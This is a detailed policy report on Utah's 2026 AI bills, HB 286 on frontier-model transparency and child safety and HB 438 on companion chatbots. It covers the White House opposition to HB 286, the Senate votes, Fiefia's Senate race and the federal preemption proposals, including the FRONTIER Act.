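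The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore a one-sentence memo dated February 12. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) states that the office is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considers it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gives no legal argument and cites no provision of the bill. Fiefia responded politely, telling KUER that he saw the memo as a sign of "future partnership and dialogue".

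On March 3 the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee. On March 6, the last day of the session, the House struck the enacting clause, the formula that gives a bill legal force, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill in the House file for bills not passed. The bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it died there, an understandable mistake since the memo was addressed to the Senate's leader. KSL made a bigger mistake in *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, which first reported that the bill had passed and later carried a correction.

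### The objections and the replies

Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked. Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about putting language in state law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". But the substitute gives the federal government no orders and excludes its lawful activities from the definition of catastrophic risk.

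Neither man seems to have made the better security objection, that foreign spies might have found a state office an easier target than the AI companies. The right to redact applies to documents that companies publish, but the quarterly reports would have gone privately to the office. Utah could have kept them out of public records, but the office would still have held summaries of the risks from the most advanced unreleased models. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026) put the Department of Commerce's spending on enforcement and reporting at only $105,000 a year, too little to pay for much security.

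Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, questioned whether security was the real motive. According to KUER, he told NPR that David Sacks, the White House adviser behind much of Trump's AI policy, had pushed to loosen controls on exporting Nvidia chips to China, which Toscano considered a much greater risk. This makes Sacks look inconsistent, but it isn't evidence for or against the bill.

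Cullimore told the Deseret News in January that Utah had always kept a "super light touch" on how companies build AI, and he objected that HB 286 might influence how they create future models. He also thought it could conflict with the intent of Trump's order, at a time when, according to Senate leaders, the White House had "backed away" from suing over Utah's existing approach. Fiefia told the committee that the bill "doesn't touch development". Cullimore's description was more accurate, because the safety plan had to cover the security of unreleased weights and a review of risks before a company used a model extensively in-house, both of which come before any public release. But the company would have chosen its own methods, so the bill would still have constrained development fairly lightly.

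Senator Dan McCay, whom Fiefia was challenging and later beat in the Republican primary, said the bill would have "driven Utah out of the AI innovation business", according to an Associated Press story carried by The Journal. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's thresholds, which exempt nearly every start-up. A large developer also could not have avoided the bill's duties just by closing a Utah office, because they do not depend on having one. The bill might still have given the state a bad name among investors, and the fiscal note did predict a "medium" increase in the regulatory burden on Utah residents or businesses. McCay also pointed out, more convincingly, that the bill went well beyond child safety.

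Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, objected to both of Fiefia's 2026 AI bills, HB 286 and HB 438, which covered companion chatbots. He told the Deseret News that the bills relied on speculative fears and "a handful of unrepresentative users", and that they might violate the First Amendment by controlling what information people can get from AI. The First Amendment argument does not fit HB 286 very well because that bill bans no chatbot output, though a court might ask whether a state can force companies to publish risk assessments.

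ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who have lost children to online harms, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders that "the risks posed by AI are not hypothetical" and called the bill "the bare minimum". Individual deaths show that the harm to children can be real, but not how common it is, which was Frazier's point. They also have little bearing on the half of the bill that deals with catastrophic risks. But a reporting rule is one way to find out how common the harm is, so the uncertainty is partly an argument for HB 286.

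Some conservatives defended the bill too. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) that if the bill had flaws, the White House should have proposed clearer definitions or different penalties. He also warned that if American states hold back, global companies will tend to follow the strictest foreign rules, from the European Union or China. His first point is difficult to answer, because even someone who thinks only Congress should regulate frontier models could have asked Fiefia to drop that half of the bill and keep the child protection plan.

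### Did the memo break the child safety exception?

An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of reneging on a compromise, citing the child safety exception in Trump's December order. The order's wording does not support this, because the exception applies only to the national legislation that Trump asked for, and the memo opposed a state bill. The law firm Mintz wrote in its *White House AI Policy Update* that the order does not exempt every state law that invokes child safety, and that the administration seems to have kept the discretion to oppose laws it finds "onerous".

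Sacks had promised more than the order did. Model Republic quoted him as saying "Kid safety, we're going to protect" and "we're not pushing back on that." The memo is hard to reconcile with that promise because it rejected all of HB 286, including the child protection plan, and offered no way to save any part of it. In the memo, the White House did not argue that HB 286 was mainly a frontier AI bill with a child safety section attached, though judging by the text that would have been a reasonable description.

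A week after the memo, Governor Cox made nearly the same distinction. He said that AI regulation should be left to the states, but he distinguished developing a model to compete with China from selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", KUER reported. His argument supports HB 286's child protection provisions much better than its provisions on catastrophic risk.

White House officials also contacted legislators in Florida, another Republican state, about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights, according to Model Republic. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that 50 Republican state lawmakers told Trump in an early March letter that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators in Utah and other states to abandon AI bills.

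## The chatbot bill, the Senate race and new federal proposals, February to December 2026

Fiefia's other AI bill of the 2026 session, HB 438, got much further than HB 286. It passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate. The bill covered companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or confidant. It would have directly regulated how companies' products could treat people in Utah, especially children, whereas HB 286 mostly left companies to write their own safety plans.

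Fiefia told the Deseret News in January that the bill drew on recommendations from the state's AI policy lab. He had met several parents whose children had formed "deep attachments" to chatbots, and one whose child had been talked through suicide by a chatbot. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children* described his plan as an attempt to make such relationships illegal. Neither the bill he introduced nor the versions senators considered would have banned them. A 15-year-old could still have had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, with limits on what it could say and what the company could do with the data.

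### What the chatbot bill would have required

The original text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) was largely about monitoring. It required companies to look for signs of trouble across a whole conversation, such as a user withdrawing from family, and not just for single alarming messages. Every three months, companies would have to publish how well this worked and how many hours people spent with the chatbot, with separate figures for minors and for the heaviest users. Starting in May 2027, they would also have to commission an outside assessment or give independent researchers access.

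A large loophole in that text let a company escape enforcement of several consumer protections, including the ban on selling children's data, if its chatbot disclosed throughout the conversation that it was an AI.

By March the bill no longer contained the monitoring rules or the loophole. The second substitute went to a Senate committee on March 2, and the full Senate voted on the fifth substitute on March 5.

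| Subject | Second substitute | Fifth substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that use remembered personal data to simulate a relationship or claim feelings, and that make social conversation the task doesn't need | Similar, but only if the company presents the chatbot as mainly a companion |
| Reminders to minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Every hour | Every three hours |
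| Encouraging minors to use drugs, drink, smoke, have sex or break the law | Banned | Company must take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to prevent it, and likewise for eating disorders and dangerous stunts |
| Copy of one's data | Both sides of the conversation | The user's own prompts |
| Parental controls | None | Time limits, control over memory and training data, and a way to shut off access |
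| Standards for limiting emotional attachment | State AI office could write them, and a company that met them would not be liable under the act | State AI office would study them and report in November 2026 |

Both versions also protected adults. A company had to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and the chatbot had to refer anyone who expressed such thoughts to a crisis service. Companies had to label advertisements. They could not sell a minor's data or collect more of it than the chatbot needed, and they needed a parent's consent to show a minor targeted advertising. The state could fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, and a court could add up to $50,000 for each violation of an order.

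The late changes weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. A child who chatted for two and a half hours would have received two reminders under the March 2 text and possibly none under the final one. The copy of the child's data would no longer have included the chatbot's replies, but parents would have gained new controls.

The narrower definition mattered most. OpenAI offers ChatGPT mainly as a general assistant, so the final bill probably would not have covered it. Adam Raine had been talking to ChatGPT, and Fiefia had described his death to legislators when arguing for HB 286. The child protection plan in HB 286 would have covered that kind of product, but by March 5 that bill had no realistic chance of passing.

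The age-check provision also protected companies too broadly. It did not require them to check ages, but a company that used a state-approved method was "not liable" for breaking the rules on minors. The drafters presumably wanted to protect a company that mistook a child for an adult despite a proper check, but the wording would also have protected one that correctly identified a 14-year-old and then skipped the reminders.

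### The vote on March 5

PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* dates the first substitute to February 11, the second to March 2 and the other three to March 5. The House passed the bill on February 20, and the Senate committee backed it 5 to 1. The lone opponent was apparently McCay, whom Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances bill to restrict AI “companion” chatbots aimed at children* (2026) lists as "Senator McKay". That article is an AI-written summary of the meeting and also misspells Fiefia's name, so its details may be unreliable. It reports that Nathan Trean of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, supported protecting young people but found several provisions "unclear, overly prescriptive and difficult to operationalize".

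Fiefia tried to meet such complaints with his third substitute for *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), which introduced the narrower definition. A fourth substitute, from Senator John D. Johnson, was stamped 47 minutes later. Two days earlier, Johnson had proposed repealing the Digital Choice Act. His substitute kept the hourly reminders and the broader definition, but moved the state AI office from the Department of Commerce to the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity and left lawsuits to the attorney general. The fifth substitute, stamped 7:35 that evening, restored Fiefia's version.

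The Senate rejected the bill 12 to 15, with two members absent, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker. A bill needs 15 votes to pass the 29-member chamber. The Senate secretary notified the House of the rejection the next day (Flowers, 2026), and the House filed the bill away. Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore had predicted in January that senators would like the bill because it focused on consumer protection, and he then sponsored it in the Senate.

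Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), another AI-written summary, reports that unnamed opponents thought the definition could sweep in tools for education and access to mental health care. The worry about education applies more to the second substitute than to the fifth, since a tutoring program that asks a student how her day went is not presenting itself as mainly a companion. The worry about mental health is stronger because some apps offer an ongoing emotional relationship as support. Utah already had a separate law on mental health chatbots, and those apps might have had to follow both.

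The same day, senators voted 29 to 0 for an app store bill with age verification rules, so they were not against protecting children online in general. A day earlier they had passed HB 276, which requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden origin labels in the images, video and audio their systems make, starting in 2027. Governor Cox signed HB 276 on March 24. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* lists Representative Ariel Defay as its sponsor, though the bill is sometimes grouped with Fiefia's. Fiefia's own technology bills in 2025 and 2026 seem to be HB 418 and HB 408, on social media data, and HB 286 and HB 438, on AI. In February 2025, LegiScan's *Utah Representative Doug Fiefia [R]* also linked him to bills on fluoride, civics education and trucks.

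### Running for the state Senate

Fiefia made AI the center of his campaign against McCay for Senate District 18. In April, Riccardi watched him meet a dozen Republican activists on a back deck in the Salt Lake City suburbs. The others raised water supplies, immigration and chemtrails, but Fiefia wanted to start with AI. "It's coming, it's here and it's going to be our biggest fight," he told them. One guest, a structural engineer, wondered whether AI was something to be scared of or no big deal.

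Asked about defying Trump, Fiefia said that standing up for states' rights matters most when one's own party is in power, because that shows it is a matter of principle. He agreed with much of what Trump said on taxes but thought the administration wanted "zero regulations on AI". That was an exaggeration, since the legislative framework that the White House published on March 20 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and would have let states keep some rules to protect children. McCay, by contrast, said that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet had not ruined society, and that he was skeptical of "anyone trying to scare society into regulations".

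Fiefia won the June 23 primary with 69.5 percent of the vote to McCay's 30.5, Broadband Breakfast reported. The State of Utah's *2026 Primary Election Certification* (2026) lists no other Republican candidate in the district. He won the seat in November.

Fiefia's margin shows that opposing Trump on AI did not ruin him with Republican primary voters, but it is poor evidence that AI won him the race. Senate President Stuart Adams and a conservative House member, Trevor Lee, lost their primaries the same night. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) reported that political scientist Damon Cann saw attentive voters as the common theme. McCay blamed high prices for gas, food and housing, according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), and noted that dozens of incumbents in other Republican states had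 lost recently. As a defeated incumbent, he has reason to prefer a national explanation, but the other upsets in Utah make his more believable.

AI companies' money does not seem to have played a visible part in Fiefia's race. Riccardi reported that a pro-AI campaign committee had spent $2.3 million against Alex Bores, a New York Democrat on Fiefia's task force who was running for Congress, but that Fiefia had not attracted similar attention.

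### A three-year freeze and the FRONTIER Act

While Fiefia campaigned, Congress was again considering preemption. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft circulated by House members, would freeze state AI laws for three years. On June 16, a week before the primary, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, sent a letter opposing it. They warned that the tech industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" to strike down state measures.

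Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then introduced a more limited bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In three areas (incident reporting, audits by outsiders and risk transparency), section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on companies that develop AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the exceptions, which are general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing rules.

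If Utah passed HB 286 again unchanged, section 9(b) as introduced would probably divide it like this:

| Part of HB 286 | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public plan for catastrophic risks | Barred | Risk transparency |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments before a release | Barred | Risk transparency |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, including 24-hour alerts | Barred | Incident reporting |
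| Quarterly summaries on internal use | Probably barred | Risk transparency, though the summaries go only to the state |
| Child protection plan and child safety assessments | Saved | Protection of minors |
| Reports of child safety incidents | Saved | Protection of minors |
| Ban on misleading the public about risks | In doubt | Resembles general law on deception, but applies only to AI developers |
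| Whistleblower protections | In doubt, but probably safe | Employment rules, outside the three areas |

The word "new" is also ambiguous. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, Utah could keep the whole bill by passing it first. If it means any obligation beyond existing general law, passing the bill early would not help.

Trahan has since proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws survive if they protect people more than the federal law does. She released a summary of the rewrite on November 19, but not the full text. HB 286 would do much better under that rule, but someone would have to compare the two laws. If the federal law required incident reports within three days but covered fewer kinds of incident, a judge and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether Utah's 15-day deadline for a longer list was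 more protective. The current bill expires with this Congress in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

Meanwhile, even without a new federal statute, the administration has pressured states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC may be right, but a state may weaken its law before a court rules, as Colorado did.

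### The December panel and the plan for 2027

On December 1 Fiefia debated preemption in Washington with Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, and Alan Butler, the head of EPIC. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to bring his transparency bill back in the coming session. He described its main duties much as he had before. According to *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, he said in March that he would work with industry between sessions to refine the approach.

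Fiefia also attacked a three-year preemption clause, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He had said much the same about ten years in 2025. Keith placed the clause in the "Frontier AI Act", but it almost certainly belongs to the Great American AI Act draft, because the June letter opposed a three-year freeze in that draft and Broadband Breakfast's descriptions of the FRONTIER Act mention no time limit. Fiefia's complaint that states could not respond to new risks is stronger against a general, temporary freeze than against section 9(b), which is permanent but covers only a few subjects and leaves states free to regulate how people use AI.

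Schruers replied that companies needed one consistent national standard and that "preemption for its own sake" was not the aim. He worried that states would define AI products differently. HB 438 is a good example, since its definition of a companion chatbot changed substantially within five weeks in a single legislature. He also complained about laws that require age checks while restricting the data a company needs to perform them. HB 438 tried to address that problem by having the state write rules for protecting and disposing of age-check data.

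He repeated the industry's argument that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most, and added that some services might leave a state. In November 2025, CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA's economist assumed preemption would bring. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging what a small company spends to comply with state laws.

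Butler wanted a federal law too, but one that matched the strongest state protections. Ordinary conflict preemption could then apply, so a state rule would give way only where it conflicted with federal law. Fiefia's bill would stand unless it interfered with a federal duty. States could still add requirements, so Schruers would not get the uniformity he wants.

The panel also discussed audits. Fiefia had dropped a mandatory audit from HB 286, but he said Utah lawmakers were considering the idea again. They were unsure how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and how to do so without expanding government. The first version of HB 438 partly addressed these conflicts by requiring an assessor who had no financial interest in the result and had not done consulting, design or engineering work for the company in the previous year. But the company would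 still have hired the assessor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Schruers said lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Section 9(b) as introduced would in any case bar new state audit requirements for frontier developers, except any allowed under its exception for minors.

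Fiefia proposed at the panel that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. This is clearer than his 2025 call for a national framework, but it is hard to reconcile with HB 286, because half of that bill dealt with catastrophic risk. It also resembles the division in the FRONTIER Act, which he might be expected to oppose.

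He can reconcile the two if the state rules are a stopgap. He told the panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, and HB 286 included a way to align Utah's incident reporting with later federal rules. But a stopgap should end once a federal law covers the same risks, and HB 286 had no general provision for that. A 2027 bill that followed his division strictly would keep the child protection plan and drop most of the catastrophic risk duties, or end them when Congress acts. Fiefia does not seem to have said publicly whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction, and his bill counted far smaller harms as catastrophic risks.
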